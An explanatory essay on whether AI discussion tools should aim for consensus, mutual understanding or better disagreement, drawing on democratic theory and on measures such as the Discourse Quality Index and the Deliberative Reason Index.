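# Should AI Discussion Tools Aim for Consensus, Understanding or Better Disagreement?

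## What is an AI discussion tool, and how does it come to have a goal?

AI discussion tools are programs that help people discuss a shared question, such as a town budget, a new law or a parking dispute. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to read what people write and answer in ordinary language. Many of these tools support deliberation, meaning discussion in which people give one another reasons, usually before a decision. Others work inside news sites and social networks, where there is no decision to make and most people only read. In both settings, the tool's objective is whatever its makers have trained, instructed or programmed it to increase.

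### Four kinds of tool

An AI mediator collects participants' views and writes statements meant to express what they share. The participants don't need to speak to each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to draft group statements from written opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

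An AI facilitator joins a live discussion and guides it by summarizing, asking questions or prompting people who have gone quiet. In the experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three strangers had five minutes to discuss by text chat how to split a donation among three charities. A language model facilitated most of the chats.

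Ranking systems determine which contributions people see and in what order, and they can do this without writing anything. This matters because hardly anyone reads everything. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) reviews research which found that users on some platforms view only 3% of comments. It also cites a finding that readers favour direct, confrontational comments that match their own views, while editors pick more articulate, conciliatory and varied ones. A news site that sorts by readers' votes will therefore show visitors a different debate from one that sorts by editors' picks, even if both have the same comments.

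The one-to-one partner talks with a single person, often to prepare them for a discussion with others. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot before joining a three-person chat about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. The chatbot helped them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Other partners argue back. For example, CONSIDER, an Oxford prototype, generates an opponent whose values clash with the user's.

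### How an objective gets into a tool

An AI discussion tool can get its goal from a reward learned from human ratings. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a forerunner of the Habermas Machine that worked this way. Its designers trained a reward model, a program that predicts how much a person would agree with a draft statement, given the question and that person's opinion. A language model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model scored each draft for each group member, and a "welfare function" combined the members' scores for each draft into one. The system then selected the draft with the highest combined score.

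The welfare function matters as much as the ratings. A utilitarian function counts everyone's score equally, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the score of the least satisfied member. Both are meant to find "agreement", but they can pick different statements. Suppose three people would score one draft 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The utilitarian function picks the first draft, which has the higher total (15 against 14), while the Rawlsian function picks the second, which has the higher minimum (4 against 1).

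A designer can also write the objective into a prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. In their simplest prompt, Parisi and colleagues told the facilitator to help the group "move towards group consensus on an exact allocation spread". The prompt gave no method, so the model relied on its earlier training for one. A longer prompt, for a facilitator that worked mainly by summarizing, defined consensus as one concrete split, a narrow range that the group could easily settle, or open recognition of a stable disagreement. The last option meant that a facilitator could succeed with a group that never agreed on anything. Li and colleagues relied heavily on prohibitions, telling their chatbot not to persuade, not to praise or criticize a stance, and not to try to make anyone less extreme.

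Ranking systems usually carry their objective in a formula. Polis is an open-source consultation platform on which people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, one at a time. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, worked out from its source code how it weights the statements from which it draws the next one:

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes a statement has received, and a and p are the shares of those votes that are "agree" and "pass", adjusted slightly so that both start at one half for new statements. E, the statement's extremity, is its distance from the centre of the map that Polis computes from the votes. It is large for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, falling from 9 when a statement has no votes to 3 when it has ten.

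If two statements have equal extremity, one that all ten voters accepted gets 121 times the priority of one that all ten rejected. With thirty voters, the ratio is 961. The formula favours both statements that people accept and statements that divide the groups. From March 2025 to July 2026, however, a bug gave every statement the same priority, so conveners were running a tool whose working objective differed from the one in its design.

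Polis also ranks statements by the product of their support in each opinion group. *Community by Design* (2025) says this measure captures a crucial goal but is largely ad hoc, so a precise formula does not necessarily come from a theory of good discussion.

A tool can also acquire a goal even later, through the measure its designers use to choose between versions. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) began with an empty "playbook" of written rules for a facilitator. One language model proposed rules after reading transcripts of real discussions and the participants' feedback. Another model compared what the facilitator would do at a given moment under the new and previous playbooks, without being told which was which. Its judgments helped determine which rules were kept.

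The judge's scoring instructions, which the researchers had tuned to match human raters, set specific standards for facilitation. A message counts as a fault if it comes while people are answering each other's reasons. Quick agreement without reasons counts as a discussion that has not started yet. If two messages both suit the moment, the shorter one usually gets an extra point. The finished playbook beat the researchers' hand-written prompts in 61.4% of test comparisons, with ties counting half, and 134 of its 274 outright wins involved rules about holding back.

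Results from live groups were more mixed. The new facilitator took about 25% fewer turns and participants reported less friction, but they rated it about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale for making the discussion productive. They had expected less of it beforehand, which may explain much of the gap. Still, Liu and colleagues concede that their judge scored each turn separately, so it rewarded silence without accounting for how a long run of silence affects a group.

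### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The judge's verdict in that study is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a good that is hard to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the good it stood for once it becomes a target. For example, a bus company that earns a bonus for punctuality can raise its score by driving past people waiting at stops, which makes the service worse.

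This can easily happen in discussion tools. Liu and colleagues tried to reward high-quality engagement in one of their tasks by paying a bonus to anyone who sent at least six substantive messages of more than five words each. That gives participants a reason to keep typing after they run out of things to say. Tessler and colleagues warn that a mediator optimized for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. Such measures can still be useful, because a proxy can track the good it stands for well enough when nobody is optimizing for it. It can stop doing so under strong optimization, so how strongly a tool rewards or optimizes for a measure matters as well as which measure it uses.

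### One street, four objectives

Four broad objectives recur in this field: agreement, mutual understanding, better argument and disagreement, and reduced polarization. An imagined case shows how much they can differ. A council asks four neighbours whether to close their street to cars. Ana has small children and wants it closed. Ben runs a bakery that depends on delivery vans and wants it open. Carla drives her disabled father to hospital and worries about parking. Dev has no firm view and tends to go along with Ana.

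A tool that aims at agreement looks for a statement that all four will sign. It might find a good plan, such as closing the street on Sunday afternoons with an exception for Carla. If Ben refuses, the tool might propose something vaguer, such as "our street should be safe and convenient for everyone". All four can sign that, but it is no use to the council.

If the tool's goal is mutual understanding, it asks Ana to explain Ben's worry until Ben agrees that her explanation is fair, and then asks Ben to do the same for Ana's. The session has gone well if each can give the other's reasons, even if neither would change their vote.

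A tool for better argument would ask Ben which deliveries could not come before nine, and ask Ana where the traffic would go instead. It would also press Dev for a reason. Dev might then discover an objection to Ana's plan, which would end a comfortable majority. The objectives conflict most clearly here, because a question that improves the discussion may leave the mediator with one fewer signature. They still partly overlap, though. Li and colleagues judged their chatbot by the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme that scores contributions for justification, respect and constructive effort, which includes seeking common ground.

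A tool can aim to reduce two kinds of polarization. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of political opponents. To reduce it, a tool might soften Ben's remark that Ana does not care who loses a job, or get the two of them talking about their years on the street. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on policies. For a tool that targets it, Ana's moving from "close it" to "close it at weekends" would be progress, whatever the reason. Ranking systems can have these aims too. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a six-month experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the social media feeds of some of its 9,386 participants, partly to try to reduce their polarization.

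Other measures of success exist, but they suit the neighbours' discussion less well. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) judged facilitators by whether groups chose the correct candidate, which 56.5% of groups with a facilitator did, against 32.6% of groups on their own. This measure works when a task has a right answer, but the neighbours' question has none that a researcher could look up. User satisfaction is easy to collect, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that it can conflict directly with good deliberation, because people may prefer validation to challenge.

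### Consensus, convergence and compromise

"Agreement" can mean consensus, convergence or compromise. A group reaches consensus when all or nearly all of its members endorse the same statement or decision. Convergence happens when participants' opinions move closer together, whether or not they endorse a common statement. In a compromise, each side gives up something it wanted and accepts a result it would not have chosen alone.

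Ana and Ben could both sign the Sunday plan without changing their beliefs, which would be a compromise and a consensus but not convergence. Their views could also move closer over an evening while they still refused to sign anything. If all four turned out to have wanted speed bumps all along, they would have a consensus without anyone having to compromise.

Studies do not always distinguish convergence from consensus. Parisi and colleagues' "consensus score" measures convergence, because it compares how closely three people's private allocations matched before and after they talked. Liu and colleagues also set a charity task, but their groups succeeded only if all three members settled on the same charity, which is consensus. In Parisi and colleagues' study, a group that openly recognized a stable disagreement would have met the goal in the summarizing prompt but received a poor consensus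 score.

### The goal problem

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, the paper that introduces CONSIDER, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that existing tools use different proxies for success. Some chatbots are designed to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale, mediators to produce statements that a group endorses, and "artificial moral advisors" to improve one person's reasoning. Each aim is defensible in some settings, but that leaves open which aim a given tool ought to have and what would justify choosing it over the others. The paper calls this "the goal problem" and treats it as a case of the wider problem of AI alignment, the difficulty of specifying what people value precisely enough that a system pursues it rather than an imperfect proxy.

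Their example is a person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration after a short talk with a chatbot. That person may have reconsidered the issue, grown tired, or deferred to a chatbot that sounded authoritative. The number is the same in each case, and a tool built to produce that number is not designed to favor one cause over another.

Perhaps no single goal fits every discussion. Tessler and colleagues note that conflict resolution may put trust and empathy first, while a business or political meeting may mainly need a text that people can sign. Another response is to combine goals. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that a mediator choose the statement with the highest value of

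α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

where coverage is how well the statement reflects the main clusters of opinion, diversity how well it reflects minority ones, and erasure how much it leaves out of the criticisms that matter most. A Sunday closure that ignored Carla's parking would lose points for erasure even if Carla had given in and signed. The scheme is a blueprint that still awaits testing, and somebody has to set the four weights. Zaghouani acknowledges that they encode normative assumptions, and suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on acceptable ranges before the discussion starts. To do that they would need some view of what the discussion is for.

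## What do theories of democracy say discussion is for?

Political decisions bind people who opposed them. If the council closes the street, Ben's vans must stop at the corner even if no one has convinced him. Deliberative democracy, a family of theories that took shape in the late 1980s, starts from this problem. Its supporters hold that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether the people who must obey it could reason about it together, and that counting votes is not enough.

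Many theories of democracy first took consensus to be the goal of discussion. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) traces the appeal of consensus to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that if everybody wants a decision, everybody can obey it and remain free. The philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that legitimate outcomes are those that "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". Because the test is whether people could reach such an agreement, a decision can pass even if some people voted against it, and a unanimous statement can fail if some people signed it because they were tired or afraid.

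### Habermas: giving reasons means trying to persuade

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named its mediator, is the theorist most closely associated with consensus. *Deliberation after Consensus* (Friberg-Fernros, Karlsson Schaffer and Holst, 2019) sets out the argument for it. Forcing a rule on people without justifying it is disrespectful, so citizens owe each other reasons. Giving someone a reason is an attempt to persuade them, and anyone who tries to persuade everybody is at least implicitly aiming at agreement. If Ana had no hope of persuading Ben, she would only be announcing her preference, which she could do by voting.

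People can have this aim without achieving it. The political scientist Michael Neblo, quoted in *Completely Theorized Agreements* (Wojciechowska 2019), compares rational discussion to poker. Players have to be trying to win for the game to be poker, but most of them lose. Similarly, a discussion can be rational only if someone is trying to find the right answer, even if no one finds it.

In *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), Habermas writes that the deliberative character of public debate depends on whether participants are trying to get at the truth and how good their arguments are, and is "not measured by the consensus reached". He expects a "flood of disagreements", which elections and majority votes settle for the time being. Citizens do need to share a rough constitutional consensus, including the idea that they obey only laws they have given themselves.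 In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022), he adds that the more varied people's ways of life are, the more public discussion has to make up for their lack of a shared outlook. Critics of the Habermas Machine, such as Palomo Hernández (2025) in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, object that its design overemphasizes agreement.

Habermas hasn't given up on agreement, however, because he thinks moral questions differ from factual ones. A bridge can carry ten tonnes whether or not drivers believe it can, but in his view a norm is justified only when everyone involved shares the conviction that it serves all of them equally. Persuading one another is therefore part of finding the answer to a moral question.

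### Gutmann and Thompson: respect where disagreement lasts

*Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, is about moral conflicts that good arguments may never settle, such as the one over abortion. Its central idea is reciprocity, the willingness to seek fair terms of cooperation for their own sake. Each side owes the other reasons that the other could accept, so appealing to its own interests isn't enough. Carla therefore has to say more than that she wants a parking space. She can argue that disabled people should be able to reach their cars, which Ana can recognize as a moral claim even if she gives it less weight.

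Gutmann and Thompson use the term "deliberative disagreement" for conflict that remains after a discussion has gone well. The two sides still differ on basic principles, but they look for a resolution they can justify to each other. The discussion has then produced mutual respect, even if nobody has changed their vote.

Dryzek and Niemeyer object that Gutmann and Thompson go too far in working out what reasonable people should conclude about particular disputes, such as abortion. The same objection would apply to an AI facilitator that screened out "unreasonable" reasons, because its designers would have decided part of the dispute in advance.

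### Mill: what opposition does for beliefs

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which long predates deliberative democracy, argues for hearing opponents whether or not the discussion ends in agreement. Suppose the neighbours are inclined to close the street and would rather not hear from Ben again. Ben may be right, and they could rule this out only by assuming that they cannot be wrong. More often, each side has part of the truth, and Ben's objection supplies something that Ana's plan leaves out. Even if Ana is right about everything, she needs an opponent to understand why. Without one, Mill thought, most people hold a true belief "in the manner of a prejudice", with little grasp of the grounds for it.

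By Mill's reasoning, disagreement benefits even the person who turns out to be right, so four neighbours who agree within a minute miss that benefit, however good their plan is. But a group can't tell from his reasoning when to stop talking and decide.

### Mouffe: what consensus can hide

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that conflict is a permanent part of politics. She calls the pursuit of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy", because an appeal to reason can conceal that one side has simply prevailed. Iris Marion Young similarly argued that when people are asked to put the common good first, the interests of the powerful easily pass for the common good, and everyone else has to set their "special" concerns aside. In the street case, four residents could sincerely agree on closure and produce a statement that looks unanimous, even though the bakery's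 staff, who live elsewhere and might lose their jobs, took no part in the discussion.

Mouffe wants opponents to stop treating each other as enemies and become adversaries, who fight hard over a decision but accept each other's positions as legitimate. She rejects positions that imply the subordination of others. She also grants that a pluralist democracy needs some consensus, though a "conflictual" one, in which people share principles such as equality and fight over what those principles mean.

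Her theory is least helpful to a group that has to make a decision, such as the council ruling on whether the bakery's vans can come on Monday. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that theorists of this school see democracy more as a way of living together in open-ended conversation than as a way of reaching collective decisions.

### Meta-consensus: agreeing on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer try to keep what is valuable in both consensus and conflict. They distinguish agreement on which values should come first, on what a policy would do, and on which policy to choose. Each kind has a less demanding counterpart: accepting the other side's values as legitimate, accepting its beliefs as credible and relevant, and agreeing on what the options are and how they relate to each other. Together, these counterparts make up meta-consensus, which people can reach while still disagreeing on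 what to choose.

Suppose Ana and Ben both accept that children's safety and the bakery's survival matter. Both trust the council's traffic count and Ben's delivery records, and both accept that the options are closing the street, closing it on Sundays and leaving it open. They have a complete meta-consensus, but Ana gives safety more weight and ranks the options in that order, while Ben gives the bakery more weight and ranks them in reverse.

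Dryzek and Niemeyer's main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options, from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, and stabilizing the road's steep slopes would have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head vote. By the end, seven jurors wanted to close the road. None of them had been hostile to the rainforest or the local community at any stage, but their beliefs about the road had changed. They came to doubt that it did much for local people's access, and took more seriously the claim that any open road would bring further development. They then saw the real choice as between closing the road and all the other options.

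This is a problem for a tool that looks for agreement early. If it had searched the jurors' opening views for the most widely acceptable option, it would probably have proposed stabilizing the slopes, but the jurors preferred closure after they had talked.

Meta-consensus can also make voting more coherent. Suppose Dev abstains and the other three vote on the street. Carla ranks Sunday closure first, the open street second and full closure last. Ben and Carla prefer Sunday closure to full closure, and Ana and Carla prefer it to the open street, so it beats each alternative by two votes to one. All three rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that if the options are lined up by how much traffic they allow, each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it.

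Now suppose the council would compensate Ben for a full closure but not for losing Sundays, his busiest day. He now ranks the open street first, full closure second and Sunday closure last. Full closure then beats Sunday closure, Sunday closure beats the open street, and the open street beats full closure, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. This cycle arises because Ben ranks the options by compensation and the others by traffic. If discussion leads all three to see the choice in the same terms, the cycle disappears.

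Computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* complicate this standard account. They suggest that deliberation tends to bring people closer to "single-plateaued" rankings, in which several options can tie for first place. The explanation based on a shared view of the issue does not apply to these rankings.

Orderly rankings can also have bad causes. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, participants' rankings of the options already lined up along a single dimension, how elitist each option was. After discussion, the rankings were just as orderly, but the dimension was now whether an option was republican or monarchist. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that political leaders had produced the earlier pattern by campaigning against a "politician's republic". A tool that measured only how orderly the rankings were would have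 shown no room for improvement.

### Why groups still need some agreement

Leaving a conflict unresolved usually favours whoever likes things as they are, a drawback that Mouffe tends to understate. If the neighbours never settle anything, the street stays open and Ben gets what he wants.

A dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado shows what limited agreement can achieve. Dryzek and Niemeyer retell it from accounts published in 1999. Between 60 and 70 people met to advise the state government, first monthly and then weekly. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians saw it as entirely a moral one. Everyone wanted less suffering and death, but this shared goal didn't break the deadlock.

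The group made progress once each side realized that the other would not change its values. They agreed in writing that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral perspectives, so they recommended both moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. Afterwards, an argument about whether being gay was a choice began to get heated, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home. This is one case, known partly through the mediator's own account, but it shows people making a joint decision without coming to view each other's lives more favorably.

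Agreement may also be evidence of truth when people who start far apart reach it through a fair exchange of arguments. However, *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) uses a computer model of arguing agents to examine how groups with limited information can reach a consensus where full information would reveal a fundamental disagreement. Agreement is therefore weak evidence when people know little about what they are agreeing to.

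### Does reaching consensus weaken reasoning?

Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer argue in *The consensus paradox* that successful deliberation may undermine itself. Deliberation improves people's reasoning because they disagree, yet it aims to end their disagreement. This matters because agreements can become outdated as new facts emerge and new people become subject to decisions they had no part in making. In one of their examples, a parliament unanimously bans abortion on the ground that an embryo has human status. Years later, it has to decide whether to allow research on embryos, and no one has examined that premise since the ban.

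They suggest this could happen because people stop developing new arguments, forget the old ones, or become afraid to depart from what everyone appears to think. If people only stop developing new arguments, later discussion still improves, but less than it would have after a less complete agreement. If they also forget or conform, discussion gets worse.

The weaker claim holds up fairly well. A majority vote can also end a discussion, but it leaves a defeated minority with a motive to keep looking for flaws. Full consensus removes that minority. The effect should be smaller when people agree for different reasons. If Ana signs the Sunday plan to protect children and Ben signs it to prevent a full closure, Ana may reopen the question after an accident, and Ben may reopen it after a month of poor sales.

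There is less evidence for the stronger claim. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave wrong answers to easy questions after everyone else in the room had done so. The experiments show that a unanimous group can sway people in the moment, but not that people who argued their way to an agreement will later forget why. Nobody had tested the paradox when the two wrote, and a University of Oslo project set out to look for it in parliamentary debates. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer also discuss the finding that members of parliament justify their positions better on less polarized issues, which seems to count against the paradox. But that finding covers debate before a decision, so what happens afterwards remains open.

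Wojciechowska replies that the result depends on what deliberation is for. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer propose to judge later discussions by the number and quality of the reasons people give. But a jury or a scientific panel is trying to reach the right answer, and it can keep doing so with fewer arguments as long as the evidence stays the same. When new evidence arrives, a group that has forgotten its reasons may not notice that one of them no longer holds.

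Under meta-consensus, people still disagree about what to do, which avoids part of the problem but not all of it. Dryzek and Niemeyer count it as an advantage that people who accept the same beliefs as credible don't have to argue about fundamentals every time. The embryo example shows how skipping that argument can become dangerous. Both arguments support keeping a record of the reasons and objections and having somebody challenge them from time to time, though neither gives groups a reason to refuse agreement. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer suggest devil's advocates and, for whole societies, institutions such as judicial review.

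### Berlin: can a system with an objective leave conflict open?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some human values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that listening cannot resolve, so politics can only maintain what he called "an uneasy equilibrium" between them. Wichers applies this to AI in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. She argues that opposition rights, courts and second chambers let people who lose a democratic decision keep their standing and try again later. An AI system has to optimize for something, so its designers settle in advance a question that democracy exists to keep open. People who lose out under an algorithm have no comparable way to challenge it. She considers this a categorical problem that no better objective could fix.

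Every tool has an objective, but that objective doesn't have to close a conflict. The summarizing facilitator in Parisi and colleagues' experiments could succeed by getting a group to openly recognize a stable disagreement. Wichers also approves of some uses of AI, including mapping trade-offs for citizens and politicians. Her best example is Team Mirai, a Japanese party whose chatbot explained the party's proposals and collected over 6,000 suggestions from voters. The party then had to decide which concerns to represent, and voters could judge its choices at the election. But the published code included a list of blocked terms that limited the chatbot's answers on some issues. The good cases in her essay are those where people can still reject the tool's output, which is a matter of degree.

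Berlin's view is a stronger objection to combining several goods in one score. The weights in Zaghouani's formula, for instance, set how large a gain in endorsement makes up for a given loss in minority opinion. If the values behind those quantities have no common measure, no such rate is correct. Participants could still agree on weights, as Zaghouani suggests, but that would be a political choice, and they ought to be able to revisit it.

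### Optimizing for conditions instead of results

A designer could try to stay out of the dispute by aiming for the conditions of a good discussion rather than a particular result. Habermas's conditions are that everyone affected takes part as an equal, and that the relevant information and proposals come up along with arguments for and against them. Professional mediators may forbid personal attacks, threats and concealing information. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes a project that derives indicators for judging language models from democratic principles. In the neighbours' discussion, a tool designed this way would check whether Carla had spoken, whether anyone had answered Ben's objection, and whether the bakery's staff had been asked, but it would not judge how the neighbours voted.

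This is feasible, but the tool would have to measure conditions by proxy too. A tool that maximized equal speaking time would press Dev to fill his share even if he had nothing to add. Minimum requirements seem safer than scores, because the tool can stop once Carla has had a fair chance to speak, whereas it could always try to raise a score further.

The conditions set for a discussion also favour some participants over others. Young argued that norms of deliberation favour a style of argument that suits well-educated, well-off men, and push aside personal stories. A tool that rewarded explicit premises and conclusions might undervalue Carla's account of a morning spent getting her father to hospital, although it may be the most relevant contribution anyone makes. Even under good conditions, the group would still need a vote or a deadline to reach a decision.

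### Which objective would each theorist choose?

Mill would choose better argument and want the tool to raise objections even when all four neighbours agreed. Gutmann and Thompson would choose a demanding kind of mutual understanding, in which Ana and Ben each offer reasons the other can accept as fair. Dryzek and Niemeyer would have the tool work towards meta-consensus, a form of agreement that a mediator would not find by looking for a statement everyone endorses.

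Habermas is harder to place, because in his theory the participants aim at agreement, which doesn't mean the tool should. Inclusion and the quality of argument would be better objectives for a tool based on his theory. Mouffe might accept a tool that reduced affective polarization, since she wants enemies to become adversaries, but she would object if it did so by presenting a real injustice as a misunderstanding. A follower of Berlin would ask for a clear account of what each option sacrifices and would leave the choice to people who can later reverse it.

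None of these theories gives a reason to bring people's policy positions closer together for its own sake. In all of them, opponents need some common ground, if only the recognition that the other side has a right to argue, and people should have to face objections to their views. The statement "Our street should be safe and convenient for everyone" falls short by all their standards, because all four neighbours could sign it without answering any objections.

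## How is the quality of a discussion measured?

To find out whether a tool improves discussion, researchers have to quantify goods that theorists disagree about. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) distinguishes measures of process, outcome and impact. Process measures score what people say to each other, outcome measures describe the group's views afterwards, and impact measures record how the discussion affected participants, such as what they learned. All of these are proxies, so each can rise without the discussion improving.

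### The Discourse Quality Index

The best-known process measure is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) based it on Habermas's conditions for good argument. Coders read a transcript one speech at a time and look for a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not decide. They code each speech that contains a demand in seven categories and skip the rest, so a clarifying question is not coded even if it changes the course of the discussion.

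Suppose Ana has asked to close the street because cars endanger children. Ben answers, "That's a ridiculous idea. It would ruin the bakery." Ana replies, "Ben is right that the bakery needs its vans. But drivers cut through here to avoid the traffic lights, so if we close the street, most of the cars that endanger our children will go elsewhere. The whole neighbourhood would be safer. Could we close it at ten, once the deliveries are done?"

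| Category | Codes | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if an interruption disrupts the speaker, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason without a clear link to the demand, 2 for one complete argument, 3 for two or more | 1 | 2 |
| Content of justification | Separate codes for group interests and the common good | Group interest | Both |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0 for only negative remarks, 1 for neither kind, 2 for at least one positive remark | 1 | 1 |
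| Respect for other people's demands | As above | 0 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 for ignoring them, 1 for disparaging them, 2 for a neutral mention, 3 for valuing them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 for holding a position, 1 for a compromise that belongs to another debate, 2 for one that fits this debate | 0 | 2 |

Steenbergen and colleagues add up only the categories whose scores vary and are correlated in a given debate. Adding all seven categories, with one point for any appeal to the common good, gives Ben 3 points out of 14 and Ana 11.

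To test the index, two coders separately rated 56 speeches from a 1998 debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons. They made the same judgment 91.5% of the time. This slightly overstates their agreement, because a third of the judgments left little room for disagreement. No speaker complained of an interruption, none offered a compromise, and all of them mentioned some group's interests. On the other two thirds, the coders agreed 87% of the time, and on the level of justification, 73%. This is respectable for such material, although both coders had helped develop the index and write its rules.

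The easiest way to raise a DQI score is formulaic courtesy. In the Commons debate, an opposition member raised a concern about the funding of men's and women's pensions. The minister, Harriet Harman, replied that the member "raises an important issue" and that it was being discussed with actuaries as part of a review. The reply received the top code for respect towards counterarguments.

Ben could do the same by saying, "Ana raises an important point, the parents here do a wonderful job, and I can see the appeal of her plan. But it's ridiculous, and it would ruin the bakery." Under the coding rules, one positive remark is enough for the top respect codes, whatever else the speaker says. Ben's total rises from 3 to 9 even though he has given Ana no new reason.

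Steenbergen and colleagues knew this rule was crude, but they had found that coders struggled to consistently apply a finer scale that weighed positive remarks against negative ones. They also left out personal politeness, because codes of conduct often require it and required politeness is poor evidence of respect. If an AI facilitator offered everyone a courteous opening line, the categories they kept would have the same problem.

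The index also omits sincerity, since coders can't observe what a speaker really wants. It doesn't measure whether claims are true, so Ben's score wouldn't drop if he invented a figure for his deliveries. It leaves out tone of voice, humour and the people who weren't part of the discussion. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers haven't agreed on a score at which a discussion counts as good, and propose comparing discussions with a best-practice case instead.

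### Can language models do the coding?

Coding messages by hand is slow, but language models can now do the work. Li and colleagues used one to score 10,486 chat messages from their reflection experiment. To suit online chat, they replaced the participation category with engagement, which records whether a speaker responds to what others have said. They took that idea from *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley's 2007 coding scheme for face-to-face and online groups. The model received the coding rules, the discussion so far and one message. It decided whether the message was relevant to the policy and, if so, gave a code and a one-sentence reason in each category. It did this three times for every message, and the researchers combined the results.

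They then had three people code each of 108 messages under the same rules. The model matched the people's combined verdict on relevance for 93.5% of messages, while all three people agreed with each other for only 84.3%. For the 89 messages that both the model and the people judged relevant, the model's total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the human totals (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). But the two totals were identical for only 14.6% of these messages and within one point for 48.3%.

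The correlation varied widely by category, from 0.74 for the level of justification to 0.31 for its content and 0.05 for respect for groups. On respect for groups, the model and the people still gave the same code to 73% of messages. Most chat messages neither praise nor insult a group, so both usually chose the neutral code, but they rarely agreed on which messages were exceptions. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model can code a category.

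Random errors of this kind matter less when comparing groups, because each group in the experiment sent about 27 messages and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. They would matter more if a facilitator used the scores to tell Dev that his last message was poor.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that always runs in the same direction. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 both as the reflection chatbot and as the judge of the discussions that followed. If participants picked up the chatbot's phrasing, the judge may have scored them higher for it. A second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced similar group scores (correlation 0.88), which makes a quirk of one model less likely, but related models may share a bias. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites research in which language-model judges agreed about surface features but missed the substance.

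### The Deliberative Reason Index

A group can give reasons politely without weighing them, so Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, look for the results of good reasoning instead. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is an attempt to measure meta-consensus. If people have come to understand an issue in the same terms, how much any two of them agree about the reasons should roughly match how much they agree about what to do.

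Participants answer a survey in private before and after the discussion. They first sort 20 to 40 statements, known as considerations, by how strongly they agree with each. In the discussion about the Bloomfield Track, the Australian rainforest road, one statement was "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism." Participants then rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten.

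The researchers take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations, one between the pair's answers on the considerations and one between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 that their orders are exactly reversed. The gap between the two correlations shows how badly the pair's agreement on reasons matches their agreement on choices. Flechtner gives the formula that combines the gaps:

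DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × Σ |r(considerations) − r(preferences)|

N is the number of pairs, r is a pair's correlation, and Σ means adding up the gaps for all pairs. The vertical bars mean only the size of each gap counts, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel out. A group scores 1 if all its gaps are zero.

This example has three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, and four considerations instead of 20. In the table, 1 marks the consideration a person agrees with most or the option they like best.

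| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars put children in danger | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The street would be nicer without traffic | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Residents need to park near home | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The bakery needs its vans | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| *Option:* close the street | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *Option:* close it on Sundays | 2 | 2 | 1 |
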